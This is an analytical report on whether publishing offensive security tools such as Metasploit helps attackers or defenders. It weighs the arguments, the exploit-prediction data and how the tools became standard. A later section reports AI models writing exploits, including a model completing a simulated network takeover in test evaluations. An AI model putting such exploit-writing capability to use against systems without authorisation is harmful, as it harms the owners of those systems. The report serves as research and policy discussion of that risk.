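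By 2006 the criticism had become personal. CRN's *Is The Metasploit Hacking Tool Too Good?* compared Moore's work to an arms dealer's. People had used Moore's tools to break a former Microsoft manager's product, and the manager called Moore the "spawn of the devil". Others at Microsoft, however, had invited him to speak to the company's programmers. Moore later told Infosecurity Magazine that he had lost several jobs over his research.

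Some critics softened their views. Marcus Ranum, security chief at Tenable, told TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* in about 2012 that a few years earlier he would have said Metasploit "absolutely increases risk". He now thought that attacks also pressed owners to harden their systems, and that nobody knew enough to say which effect was larger. Lindstrom still thought the tool did more harm than good.

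### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

By 2019 people were arguing about "offensive security tools", a category that includes programs an intruder uses after getting in, such as Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a Windows machine. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a hostile reply to critics of these tools, quotes Andrew Thompson, who worked at the breach-investigation company Mandiant, as writing that releasing them to everyone had "no viable justification". Thompson objected to putting the tools on the public internet, not to penetration testing.

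The quarrel intensified that December when BC Security released version 3.0 of PowerShell Empire, a free program for controlling machines after a break-in. BC Security predicted that malware authors and APTs (advanced persistent threats, well-resourced intruders who often work for governments) would continue to make Empire a major threat. Richard Bejtlich, a former security chief at Mandiant, responded on Twitter, "SO WHY ARE YOU UPDATING IT?" *2020-009-Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)* (2020), the notes to a podcast, collects his tweet and many of the replies.

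Defenders disagreed among themselves. One wrote that their team struggled to keep up even with a dozen full-time detection specialists and a budget in the millions, and wondered how the arms race helped smaller organisations. This defender still had trouble seeing the tools as harmful on balance. The following July Olaf Hartong, who builds detections for a living, gave a talk called *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why* (2020).

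### The case against publication

The critics' main argument is that free attack tools save attackers the time and money they would need to build their own. Attackers have limited amounts of both, so a free tool leaves them more for everything else they do, and publishing it leads to more attacks or better ones. In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich argued that penetration testers were doing the adversary's research and development for free, even though the industry's own slogan was to make intrusions more costly for the adversary.

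Attackers clearly use public tools. Bejtlich named an Iranian group that used Empire, and *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) mapped which groups had copied code from open-source tools. It is much harder to establish what these groups would have done without them. Amit Serper, another security researcher, replied to Bejtlich that without Empire, APTs would build their own tools, which defenders would know nothing about. Bejtlich conceded that he could not tell whether the top groups had stopped using their own tools or had never had any.

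daniel-infosec, in *Adding to the Dialogue*, a defence of Thompson, answers that criminals who had to build their own tools would have less to spend on other things. That seems right as far as it goes, but the size of the saving matters. Someone could estimate it by following particular groups after a free tool disappeared or stopped working. If they moved to another free tool within a week, withholding the first one would have achieved little. If they went quiet for months, Thompson would have a strong case.

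Bejtlich adds that public tools make it harder to work out who is responsible for an attack. A program that only one group uses is a clue to that group's identity, while anyone could be using Metasploit. *Misconceptions* grants this and tells defenders to find other evidence. It also says that defenders detect popular tools more easily because they know them well.

The argument about unskilled attackers adds that open tools create more new attackers than new defenders. Few people can write a reliable exploit, and the top groups choose a limited set of targets. Once a tool packages their skill, any petty criminal can use it, including against organisations no top group would bother with. On this view, the harm falls on the organisations least able to respond. Joshua Corman, then at the internet company Akamai, expressed part of this argument as what he called HD Moore's Law: "Casual attacker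 power grows at the rate of Metasploit." Lindstrom thought a company could use Metasploit to lower its own risk while raising the total risk to everyone.

Supporters reply that a tool is only part of an attack, and that beginners still have to find a target and avoid being noticed. *Misconceptions* compares having the tool to knowing how to rob a cash machine but still needing to find an insecure one.

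But attackers can easily go unnoticed in organisations where nobody is watching for them. Bejtlich cited a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 35% of organisations with a chief information officer had no security staff. To test the argument, researchers would need to know how many separate attackers used a technique before and after a tool made it easy, how skilled they were, and what kinds of organisation they attacked. Counting attacks would not be enough, because one competent gang can attack thousands of machines.

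### The case for publication

Supporters often say that capable attackers write, buy or steal exploits before anyone publishes them, so publication gives those attackers little and gives administrators code they lacked. In *Open-Source Tool Roots Out More Exploits* (Fisher, 2005), Moore said that most Metasploit modules were based on public exploit code. He said that in a handful of cases his team had released the first public exploit for a flaw, then discovered that underground groups had had their own for quite some time.

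Moore had described his modules differently when he was promoting them. In the announcement of version 2.0, he wrote that many of the exploits were "either the only ones publicly available" or much more reliable than the alternatives. He also considered the typical public exploit useless for professional work. If he was right, Metasploit gave criminals as well as testers more than they could get elsewhere. The best attackers may still have gained nothing, but the critics worry mainly about everyone else, including the many amateurs who have no access to an exploit held by one underground group. Researchers can partly test the supporters' claim by comparing the date of each published exploit with the first known attack on the same flaw, provided they also consider how many attackers were involved before publication.

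A related argument is that restricting attack tools doesn't keep them from attackers. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool, vetted their customers, yet *Misconceptions* reports that most of the Cobalt Strike servers visible on the internet ran pirated copies. daniel-infosec replies that an imperfect barrier may still be worth having. Judging that would require knowing how long restricted tools take to leak and who gets them first.

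Moore's favourite argument was that publishing exploits gets machines patched. He told Lemos that many organisations do not patch until someone releases a working exploit, and that a demonstration helps administrators get the money to do it. If that is true and owners patch quickly enough, publication should leave fewer machines vulnerable. Publication has also prompted some software companies to act. Early in 2006, after Moore published an exploit for a flaw in Windows, Microsoft released its patch five days ahead of schedule, according to CRN. That July he published a new browser flaw every day. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, responded quickly. Apple did not reply, though it later fixed one of the problems.

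Machine owners can be slower to act. David Litchfield, a vulnerability researcher, demonstrated an exploit for a Microsoft database program at the Black Hat conference. In 2003 someone used much of his code in the SQL Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 systems even though a patch was available. Litchfield told TechTarget that this "shook my academic bubble". He still supported tools like Metasploit, but thought researchers had to consider the effects of what they released.

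One could test Moore's claim by comparing patching rates for similar flaws with and without a public exploit, and checking whether any extra patching happens before or after the attacks. Even a positive result would not quite settle the matter, because a penetration tester can demonstrate an exploit to a client privately. Michael Yip, one of Bejtlich's supporters on Twitter, asked why security people could not innovate as the defence industry does, without sharing the results with the adversary.

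The argument from detection is stronger because it explains why defenders would want the actual code. They need to study a tool to recognise it on a network, and a public release gives all of them a sample at once. For *The OST map*, Litvak compiled open-source attack tools in many configurations, collected patterns from the machine code and searched for them in millions of malware samples. The patterns also served as detection rules, which exposed malware campaigns that had gone unnoticed. Public tools can also prompt new protections. In *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, scriptjunkie (2019) credits Mimikatz with leading Microsoft to build Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords against a whole class of theft.

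However, daniel-infosec doubts that even a quarter of organisations can quickly detect and respond to new threats, and proposes a large survey to find out. Security companies can supply detections to customers who can't write their own, but they are not always quick either. According to CRN, none of 26 virus scanners detected an exploit Moore made for Internet Explorer in 2006. Empire 3.0 gave defenders a sample, but it also included new ways to evade Microsoft's antivirus software. The useful comparison would be between how long after a tool's release most organisations have a working detection and how soon criminals start using it. Bejtlich would shorten the wait for detections by having researchers publish detection advice with each tool. That seems a modest request, and Hartong promised something similar in a talk for tools already in circulation.

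Finally, supporters say that newcomers learn by running, reading and changing other people's code. If only established professionals could get it, outsiders without money or contacts would struggle to enter an industry that is short of staff. scriptjunkie expects open tools to improve the industry's talent pool over the long run. daniel-infosec accepts that restrictions would keep some people out, but thinks this might be good, as in medicine, where patients want some assurance that their doctor is competent. A survey of working defenders could show how much they learned from free tools, but it couldn't settle how much risk strangers should bear for someone's education. The argument also may not need the newest code, since students can learn a great deal from old exploits on a practice machine.

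### Judging each tool separately

Publishers can release some tools and withhold others. Fyodor told Hinge and Prickett (2005) that trying to limit Nmap to "good guys" was a lost cause, and that he would stop developing it if it ever ceased to be a net benefit. But he kept another of his programs, Ndos, private. It could knock a large company's website offline, and he feared people would use it more for abuse than for anything constructive.

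In *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, Daniel Miessler proposes judging an attack tool by whether defenders can learn from it. If organisations can learn from a tool and improve their defences, he leans heavily towards publishing more like it. If a tool is so good, or the defenders so weak, that learning is pointless, he is willing to discuss controls. By that test, the same tool could be helpful among banks and harmful among small town governments.

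In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill (2020) suggests more specific questions. Could an attacker of average skill exploit the flaw without the tool? Is there a patch, and have users had a reasonable time to install it? Could users find out whether they were affected without the tool? Most of these questions have factual answers, at least in principle, but a researcher usually has to guess at them before release. Caudill once published a full account of the mistakes in a piece of ransomware, which helped victims recover their data but could also have helped the criminals fix their code. A couple of years later, he was still unsure whether publishing it had been ethical.

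In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs the company's attack-simulation team, writes that sharing among professionals has usually been worth the harm. Less experienced attackers had to read carefully, set up a lab and fix their failures before they could use a published technique, and defenders could use the delay. Fussell thinks AI models trained on those publications are shortening that delay. He expects researchers to keep teaching the basics in public but to move their newest work into private groups, which would make it harder for newcomers to enter the field and for security companies to build detections from public research.

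## What the data show about published exploits and attacks

Attackers exploit only a few per cent of disclosed software flaws, but a much larger share of those with a public exploit. Researchers have had enough records from security companies to show this since about 2019. It is harder to establish whether publishing an exploit causes attacks, because exploit writers and attackers tend to be interested in the same flaws.

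### Public exploits as a warning sign

In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) studied the 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018 to help companies decide which flaws to fix first. Using records of attacks from four security companies, they found that attackers had exploited 921 of the flaws, or 3.7%, within a year of publication. They then looked for proofs of concept in Exploit-DB, a public archive, and for weaponised exploits in Metasploit and two other frameworks.

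| Vulnerabilities | Number | Exploited within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| With a proof of concept | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With a weaponised exploit | 283 | 37.1% |

A flaw with a weaponised exploit was thus ten times as likely to be attacked as the average flaw. But the same figures imply that only about 105 of the 921 exploited flaws had a weaponised exploit, and about 365 had a proof of concept. Even if no flaw had both, about half of the 921 had neither. Attackers evidently managed without public code much of the time, or found it where the researchers did not look.

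Jacobs and colleagues turned these records into a formula using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating a probability from several facts at once. Each fact about a flaw adds to or subtracts from a total, *L*, and the probability of exploitation within a year is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

where e is about 2.718. The full formula has 16 variables. The table below applies it to a flaw in a Microsoft product that lets an attacker run code remotely and whose CVE entry links to three web pages. The links contribute 1.01 times the natural logarithm of their number plus one, which comes to 1.40.

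| Fact | Adds to *L* | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −6.18 | −6.18 | 0.2% |
| Microsoft product | 2.44 | −3.74 | 2% |
| Remote attack | 0.23 | −3.51 | 3% |
| Runs the attacker's code | 0.57 | −2.94 | 5% |
| Three links | 1.40 | −1.54 | 18% |
| Proof of concept | 1.50 | −0.04 | 49% |
| Weaponised exploit | 2.00 | 1.96 | 88% |

The odds of exploitation are about 4.5 times as high when a proof of concept exists, and about 7.4 times as high when a weaponised exploit does. The risk is 18% without the two exploits and 88% with them, but publishing them may not account for the whole difference. A flaw being in Microsoft software raises the odds more than a weaponised exploit does, presumably because so many people run Microsoft software. The odds would also nearly triple if the CVE entry had ten links rather than three. Links show that people consider a flaw important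 rather than causing attacks, and a Metasploit module may partly be a sign of the same thing.

The formula can help predict attacks even if published exploits don't cause them. In a test on later flaws, a company that fixed everything scoring 7 or more on CVSS, the industry's 10-point severity scale, would have fixed 2,773 flaws, including 63% of the exploited ones. With the formula, it could have fixed as many exploited flaws by fixing 1,091 in total. The formula gave BlueKeep a 95% chance of exploitation, the highest of any flaw in the year after the sample, and criminals exploited it that November.

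Jay Jacobs, the paper's lead author, discussed the 37% figure on a podcast in January 2021. He called the link between Metasploit modules and attacks "a correlation" and said the data alone can't show whether it is causation (transcript in Mellinger, *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?*, 2021).

### When exploit code comes before the patch

The Cyentia Institute, a research firm Jacobs co-founded, also studied the question with Kenna Security, which sold vulnerability management software. Their *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020) followed 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited by mid-2020. When someone published exploit code before the patch came out, attacks began an average of 47 days earlier than when the patch came first.

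Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute proposed three explanations and tested them in *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021). By then they had data on almost 60,000 flaws, and scan and repair records from nearly 500 organisations.

One hypothesis, similar to Moore's argument, was that publishing exploit code early gets machines fixed sooner. The data showed no sign of this. Fixes took a mean of 63 days when the exploit came before the patch and 53 days when the patch came first. According to SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows*, organisations had fixed 46.3% of affected systems after three months when the exploit came first, and 49.1% when the patch did.

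However, Kenna and Cyentia counted these days from the publication of the CVE entry, so a late patch would lengthen the count no matter how worried the owners were. Moore's main complaint was also about owners who had a patch and did not install it. Volume 7 compares exploits released before the patch with those released after it, so it does not test most of his argument.

Another hypothesis was that early exploit code helps defenders detect attacks, which would make the attacks only seem to start earlier. Most network sensors recognise an attack by its signature, a traffic pattern that a security company has already described. But signatures took a median of 27 days to appear when the exploit came before the patch, compared with four days when the patch came first. Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute suspect that publishing an exploit early disrupts the coordination between researchers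 and software makers that normally gives signature writers a head start.

They also checked how many attacks were caught on the first day sensors had a signature for each flaw. Sensors recorded first-day attacks on 17% of the flaws, but those attacks made up less than 0.2% of all activity recorded over the study. If these flaws had already been under heavy attack for months, one would expect a large burst at the start.

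The remaining hypothesis was that early exploit code helps attackers. With the longer records, attacks came 98 days earlier on average when the exploit code came out before the patch. Flaws with public exploit code, regardless of when it appeared, also saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as other exploited flaws, across six times as many organisations. Among flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, those with public exploit code saw almost 30 times as much activity.

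Some of the 98 days probably reflects slow patches, because Kenna and Cyentia measured from the patch, and exploits are more likely to precede a patch when the patch is slow. Suppose attackers start using two flaws 60 days after each becomes public. One flaw gets a patch on the first day and the other after 40 days. Attacks on the second flaw then start 20 days after its patch instead of 60, although the attackers were no faster. Kenna and Cyentia also warned readers not to get attached to the exact number, which grows with the length of the study.

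They were less cautious about the cause, writing that they had "ruled out all other hypotheses that might explain this shift", though they had tested only two alternatives. Jacobs went further in Computer Weekly, saying that "publicly sharing exploit code benefits attackers more than defenders". That claim covers exploits published long after a patch, which include many Metasploit modules. A Cyentia Institute post, *I once called vuln researchers NVPs. Are they MVPs instead?*, usefully distinguishes the release of exploits, which the results concern, from the disclosure of vulnerabilities, which its author thinks generally works well.

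### Other explanations for the same numbers

The simplest alternative explanation is that module authors and attackers choose the same flaws. Both want flaws in widely used software that can be exploited over a network and give control of the machine. The EPSS formula includes variables for the software's maker and a few properties of the flaw, but not for how many machines are exposed or how hard the exploit is to write.

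Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute had noticed something similar in volume 6. Exploit code often appeared around the same time as the patch. They thought this was better explained by everyone realising at once that the flaw was important than by one causing the other.

Sensors detected attacks on 21% of the flaws in volume 6 before anyone published exploit code. The share attacked before publication is higher in more recent data, at least for prominent software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, examined flaws that 13 large US firms, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026. Of the 221 that attackers exploited, 57% were already under attack when the firms disclosed them. If someone writes a Metasploit module after reading about such an attack, the module strengthens the correlation between modules and attacks without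 having caused the first attack, though it may still let many more people attack the same flaw.

The sensors could also exaggerate the difference, because security companies can write a signature from a public exploit, while an attack that nobody has described may go undetected. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit attacks for which no signature exists. But to account for the whole difference, the sensors would have to miss about 14 out of every 15 attacks on flaws without public code, assuming that attackers were equally active against both groups and that the sensors caught every attack on flaws with public code.

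Some of the recorded activity is also harmless. Penetration testers and researchers run public exploits too, and a sensor may be unable to distinguish their tests from attacks. Kenna had already had trouble with this kind of data in Verizon's 2016 report on data breaches. Its section on vulnerabilities, which Kenna supplied, listed FREAK, a weakness in encrypted web connections, among the ten flaws attackers exploited most. Trail of Bits' *The DBIR's 'Forest' of Exploit Signatures* (2016) argued that this was impossible. To use FREAK, an attacker had to intercept the connection and then spend about $75 on computing to decrypt each session.

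Kenna counted an exploitation as successful when a scanner reported a flaw, a sensor raised an alert about it and there was some further sign of a break-in. Trail of Bits, a security company, concluded that Kenna had mostly counted alerts. Supposed FREAK attacks peaked while a University of Michigan project was scanning the whole internet for the weakness. Kenna's chief executive admitted that the company had not checked the analysis before sending it to Verizon, and Verizon's 2017 report had no chapter from Kenna.

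The later reports with Cyentia used more sources and a different analysis, so this episode does not discredit them, but they still depended heavily on sensors. Kenna also had a commercial interest in showing that exploit code is an important warning sign, since it sold a service for deciding which flaws to fix first.

The best evidence of causation would come from following one flaw closely as its exploit becomes public, and Microsoft's count of BlueKeep crashes came close to that. BlueKeep had been an attractive target all summer, so its appeal can't explain why crashes jumped on the day Metasploit's module appeared. The module very likely caused the increase, whoever was running it. Researchers could learn much more about Metasploit from similar counts over time for a few hundred modules, with tests separated from attacks, than from the 37% figure.

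### Older studies of disclosure

Economists and information-systems researchers had earlier studied the related question of what happens when someone announces a vulnerability to everyone at once instead of first telling the software's maker. Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared the two practices in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms.

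Immediate public disclosure made an early first attack more likely and spread attacks to more of the firms. The effect was greater when many other vulnerabilities were coming out, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. Yet the total number of attacks was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra write in an LSE business blog post that attacks on publicly disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They infer that publicity sped up countermeasures, after which attackers moved on to other flaws.

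This partly supports the case for publication. If Ransbotham and Mitra are right, publicity pushes defenders to act. But earlier attacks could still hurt firms that respond slowly, even if the total stays the same. Ransbotham and Mitra say that weaker and poorer parts of society may suffer more of the harm.

Evidence also supports a more controlled approach, in which companies buy vulnerabilities from researchers and report them to the software makers before making them public, so the flaws still get patched. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, analysed two years of security alerts and found that this arrangement slowed the spread of attacks and reduced both their number and the risk that a flaw would be attacked at all.

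These results are hard to compare with Kenna and Cyentia's fifteenfold difference. Ransbotham and his colleagues compared ways of announcing a flaw, and an announcement may or may not include working code. Their alerts also have the same weakness as other sensor data. Still, they found that attacks can start earlier without becoming more numerous, which is a good reason not to treat the 98 days as a measure of total harm.

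Attacks before disclosure can also be few in number. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a 2012 study in which Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Disclosure apparently helped a great many other attackers, though the original ones gained nothing from it.

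### Metasploit's share of the supply

Metasploit supplies a small part of the free exploit code available. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) counted the vulnerabilities with new exploits in three public collections in 2022. It found 94 in Metasploit, 196 in Exploit-DB and 1,591 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Metasploit accounted for about 5% of the entries, and some of those vulnerabilities probably appeared in the other collections too.

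On the 2021 podcast, Jacobs estimated that GitHub's monthly total of exploits had risen from 10 or 20 in 2017 to about 60, while Metasploit's had barely changed. Anyone can post code on GitHub without review. To find the exploits, his team read 600 or 700 repositories by hand and used them to train a program to recognise the rest. Some supposed exploits only checked a version number. Jerry Gamblin, Kenna's head of security research, added that some proofs of concept work only if the user already has full control of the machine.

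So not all of the 1,591 entries on GitHub are easy to use in an attack, and a beginner might get more use out of Metasploit's 94 modules. But withdrawing those modules would still leave a competent attacker with plenty of code to adapt. The small number of modules also supports the idea that attackers and module authors choose similar targets. Metasploit's developers covered only about eight vulnerabilities a month, so they could concentrate on those most worth attacking.

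Criminals also have their own suppliers. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared several lists of vulnerabilities with the attacks recorded by Symantec, a security company. It concluded that Exploit-DB was an unreliable guide to real attacks, but that criminals did exploit the vulnerabilities targeted by exploit kits, which are packages of ready-made attacks sold on the black market. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) studied this trade on a prominent Russian cybercrime market. Someone with money and contacts could buy a kit from such a market, so a free module may give them less uplift than it would give a teenager who has neither.

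Litvak's 2020 map of 129 open-source attack tools is better evidence of actual use than a correlation between lists of flaws. It also includes programs that intruders use after breaking into a system, which EPSS does not cover.

Defenders also use public exploits, though often after a delay. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes Encore, a program that turns proofs of concept into rules for finding attacks in a computer's logs. Its developers evaluated 45 vulnerabilities. For 33 of them, a Python proof of concept had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule. A tool like Encore could shorten that delay, but only if proofs of concept stay public.

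### How soon attacks follow disclosure

Exploits for serious flaws now appear quickly. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* also looked at severe vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those known to be under attack. Where a public proof of concept existed, it appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure.

Some estimates of the speed of attacks are much more extreme. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces the Zero Day Clock, a chart of the average time from a vulnerability's publication to its exploitation. The average falls from 2.3 years for vulnerabilities published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in the first half of 2026. A second dataset, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives a median of around 550 days for 2019 to 2021 and between 3 and 11 days for 2024 to 2026.

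Part of this fall occurs because both charts use data only up to 1 July 2026. A vulnerability published in 2018 had eight years to be exploited, and a late exploit raises the average for 2018. One published in June 2026 is in the charts only if someone exploited it within a month. As slower exploits of recent vulnerabilities appear, they will raise the recent averages.

The Zero Day Clock also counts a vulnerability as exploited when exploit code first becomes public, which may be well before or after an attack. It can't be used to test whether publication leads to attacks, because it treats the two as the same event.

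Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident centre, collected 5,620 dates on which attackers had supposedly exploited a vulnerability. They then found that 40% of the dates came from Exploit-DB and recorded only the publication of exploit code. After they corrected the error, the number of vulnerabilities that seemed to have been attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

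Most of the remaining dates were also imprecise. Of the 3,756 vulnerabilities in the final data, 2,401 had only the date on which someone added them to a catalogue, and 875 had dates from first-hand observations, such as an attack on a honeypot. After excluding days when a catalogue added a large backlog, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 298 days between disclosure and the first evidence of exploitation, counting only vulnerabilities where the evidence came after disclosure. Their data include many old vulnerabilities, so this does not refute a recent acceleration, but it does show that the measured delay depends heavily on what counts as an attack and who is watching for one.

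Mosk found that the median time to the first evidence of an attack was zero days for exploited flaws in the large US firms' products and 175 days for those in Chinese firms' products. Mosk concludes that attacks on Chinese products come to light later, not that they are rarer. Many of the exploited Chinese products were routers and cameras, which few people monitor closely.

Attacks on important flaws probably come sooner than they did in 2019. Data from more than one source show a large fall in the time to attack. But neither chart can show how much faster attackers have become, or how much of the change is due to open tools.

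### Exploits written by AI

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them with little human help. The companies could use the model to check their own software and open-source code. Other companies and outside researchers did not have it, so Mosk had something close to an experiment.

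Mosk compared the change in the number of vulnerabilities disclosed by 13 Glasswing firms with that at Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. Another comparison used 26 large firms outside China, with data up to May 2026, before Anthropic widened access.

The number of Glasswing vulnerabilities with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the other large firms, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. But the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws that offer the best return, so more exploits do not automatically lead to more attacks.

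This is some of the best evidence against judging the danger of public exploits by counting them, but it doesn't show that exploits are harmless. If attackers always choose the few most useful exploits, one excellent Metasploit module could matter more than a hundred mediocre proofs of concept. The numbers are also so small that Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. Three months is also a short time when many owners are slow to patch.

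AI models are also changing how much work a module saves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests whether models can write working exploits in a controlled setting, and Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of the attack goals. Among public models of the time, the best scores Mosk gives are 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview also completed a simulated takeover of a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

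Exploits for certain common types of flaw, such as SQL injection, should be especially easy to automate. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) notes that these exploits follow recognisable patterns and suggests that templates could greatly speed up writing them. A capable model may not even need a template, in which case an attacker or penetration tester with access to one would gain little from a ready-made module.

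Delaying a module therefore holds attackers back for less time than it used to. Metasploit released its BlueKeep exploit nearly four months after the patch, and much of that time went on work that a strong model might do in hours. The delay still protects people if attackers can't use such a model, but if they can, it mainly holds up the testers who rely on Metasploit.

A tested module is more useful for flaws that are harder to exploit. Its developers have already tried it on different versions of the target, while a model's first attempt may crash the machine and alert its owner. The strongest public models in those tests missed more than half of their goals, though stronger models have come out since. AI developers also restrict dangerous uses of their public models and loosen those restrictions only for vetted security professionals. Metasploit has no such restrictions and doesn't require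 an account that someone could close, so its modules are probably most useful to attackers who can't get a capable model to help them.

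## How these tools became standard in penetration testing

Penetration testers adopted Nmap, Nessus and Metasploit because the tools worked well and were free at first; no standards body ever required them. Programmers then bundled the tools into ready-made toolkits, teachers wrote courses around them, and handbooks for testers named them, which made them the default choice for newcomers.

Employers now expect applicants to know these tools. O*NET's *Technology Skills*, a US Department of Labor page on penetration testers, marks four security products as "In Demand", meaning employers frequently mention them in job postings. The four are Metasploit, Nmap, Nessus and Burp Suite (a program for testing websites).

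### What testers said they used

Every few years, Nmap's creator, Fyodor, asked subscribers to the Nmap mailing list to name their favourite security tools. *2006 Tool Survey Released* (Fyodor, 2006) reported 3,243 responses. Nessus came first, and Metasploit made the list for the first time, along with two commercial exploit frameworks. SAINT and SARA, two scanners descended from SATAN, fell 67 and 46 places respectively.

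Fyodor (2011) reports in *SecTools.Org relaunched based on your survey responses!* that almost 3,000 people answered the next survey. The resulting list, *Top 125 Network Security Tools*, ranked Metasploit second, up from fifth, and Nessus third. Wireshark, which records network traffic, came first.

These surveys probably exaggerate the popularity of attack tools. Fyodor polled Nmap's own users, so he left Nmap out of the results, and DShield's *Top 100 security tools* quotes him acknowledging that this audience slightly favoured "attack" tools. He also asked people which tools they liked, which may differ from the tools they used at work.

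More recent evidence is more limited. For *12 Top Pentesting Tools for Offensive Security Pros*, the testing company NetSPI polled its own team of more than 300 testers. The 12 tools include Burp Suite, Nmap and Metasploit but not Nessus. NetSPI gives no percentages, and it lists its own platform third.

### Toolkits and courses

Testers once had to find, install and configure dozens of programs. The live CD removed most of that work because it holds a complete operating system with the tools already installed. The system runs from the disc without changing the computer.

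*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) described two of these discs. A security professional made Knoppix STD in 2004 to help teach others. It had Nmap and Nessus but not Metasploit, and it received no updates after its creator left the project. The makers of two earlier collections created BackTrack together in 2006. It offered over 300 tools, including Nmap and Metasploit, and "quickly became and remains a favorite toolset among security professionals".

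BackTrack rose from 32nd to seventh between Fyodor's two surveys. Its successor, Kali Linux, comes from OffSec, a company that trains and certifies penetration testers. Kali comes with Nmap and Metasploit ready to run, while the maker of a rival tool has to persuade people to install it. But a tool could succeed without being preinstalled. The 2008 version of BackTrack did not include Nessus, which testers ranked near the top both before and after that release.

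The toolkits also made teaching easier, because a teacher could assume every student had the same programs. OffSec publishes a free online Metasploit course, Metasploit Unleashed, and students can practise on Rapid7's free Metasploitable machine. Some introductory courses leave the tools for later. One on FutureLearn, an online teaching platform, teaches the main steps of a penetration test without requiring students to know the technical details and tools.

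### Programs that read each other's results

Nmap can save its results in a structured format that other programs can read. Moore's Nlog was an early program that did this. By 2008, according to Scarfone and colleagues, many vulnerability scanners could accept port scan results instead of repeating the scan.

Scanners also became linked to Metasploit. Retina, a commercial scanner, could launch a Metasploit exploit to confirm a flaw it had reported. Such links make a popular tool harder to replace. A new port scanner might be faster than Nmap, but a tester who switched to it would need their other programs to be able to read its output.

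### What the published methods say about the tools

NIST SP 800-115, written by Scarfone and colleagues, is a guide for US federal agencies that others may use voluntarily. An appendix sorts BackTrack's tools by purpose. It lists Nmap under four headings, including penetration testing, and Metasploit under two. The guide states that naming a product is "not intended to imply recommendation or endorsement".

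The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) is much less cautious. Despite its name, volunteers wrote it, beginning in early 2009 after an argument about whether penetration testing was worth anything. Its technical guidelines, from around 2011, describe a list of tools as "mandatory to complete a penetration test with the expected results". PTES calls BackTrack "the platform of choice" and Metasploit "both incredibly powerful and complex". The software list includes Nessus and Metasploit but not Nmap, which BackTrack already contained.

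Few testers can have followed the list exactly. It specifies a model of handheld radio scanner and warns that using one in Florida, Kentucky or Minnesota requires an amateur radio licence. The guidelines also say that they are "only baseline methods", and they weaken "mandatory" to "could be required" for the software. Some of the volunteers also had an interest in which tools were chosen. PTES's *FAQ* lists among them an engineer at Tenable, which makes Nessus, and Dave Kennedy, who wrote another tool on the list.

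Testing companies seem to have used such documents as references. Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people, mostly in the UK, around 2015 for *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*. Of these, 32 worked for companies that sold tests, and all 32 described their method as their own, with some influence from published ones. Sixteen mentioned OWASP's material, ten a manual called OSSTMM, six PTES and three NIST. One called SP 800-115 "old and invalid" but said new payment-card rules had made it more prominent.

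Metasploit was on Fyodor's list two years before Scarfone and colleagues named it, which also suggests that the handbooks documented testers' habits more than they shaped them.

### The exam that limits Metasploit

OffSec's best-known qualification is the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), currently called OSCP+. Candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines on a private network, then another 24 hours to submit a report. OffSec tells them to connect using Kali Linux but restricts their use of Metasploit, which is included in Kali.

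OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, last edited in April 2026) allows candidates to use Metasploit's exploit, auxiliary and post-exploitation modules against only one machine. The choice of machine is final once they run a module, even if the attack fails or they only wanted to check for a vulnerability. The same limit applies to Meterpreter, a Metasploit payload. OffSec bans Nessus and other mass scanners, automatic exploitation tools and AI chatbots, but allows Nmap on every machine.

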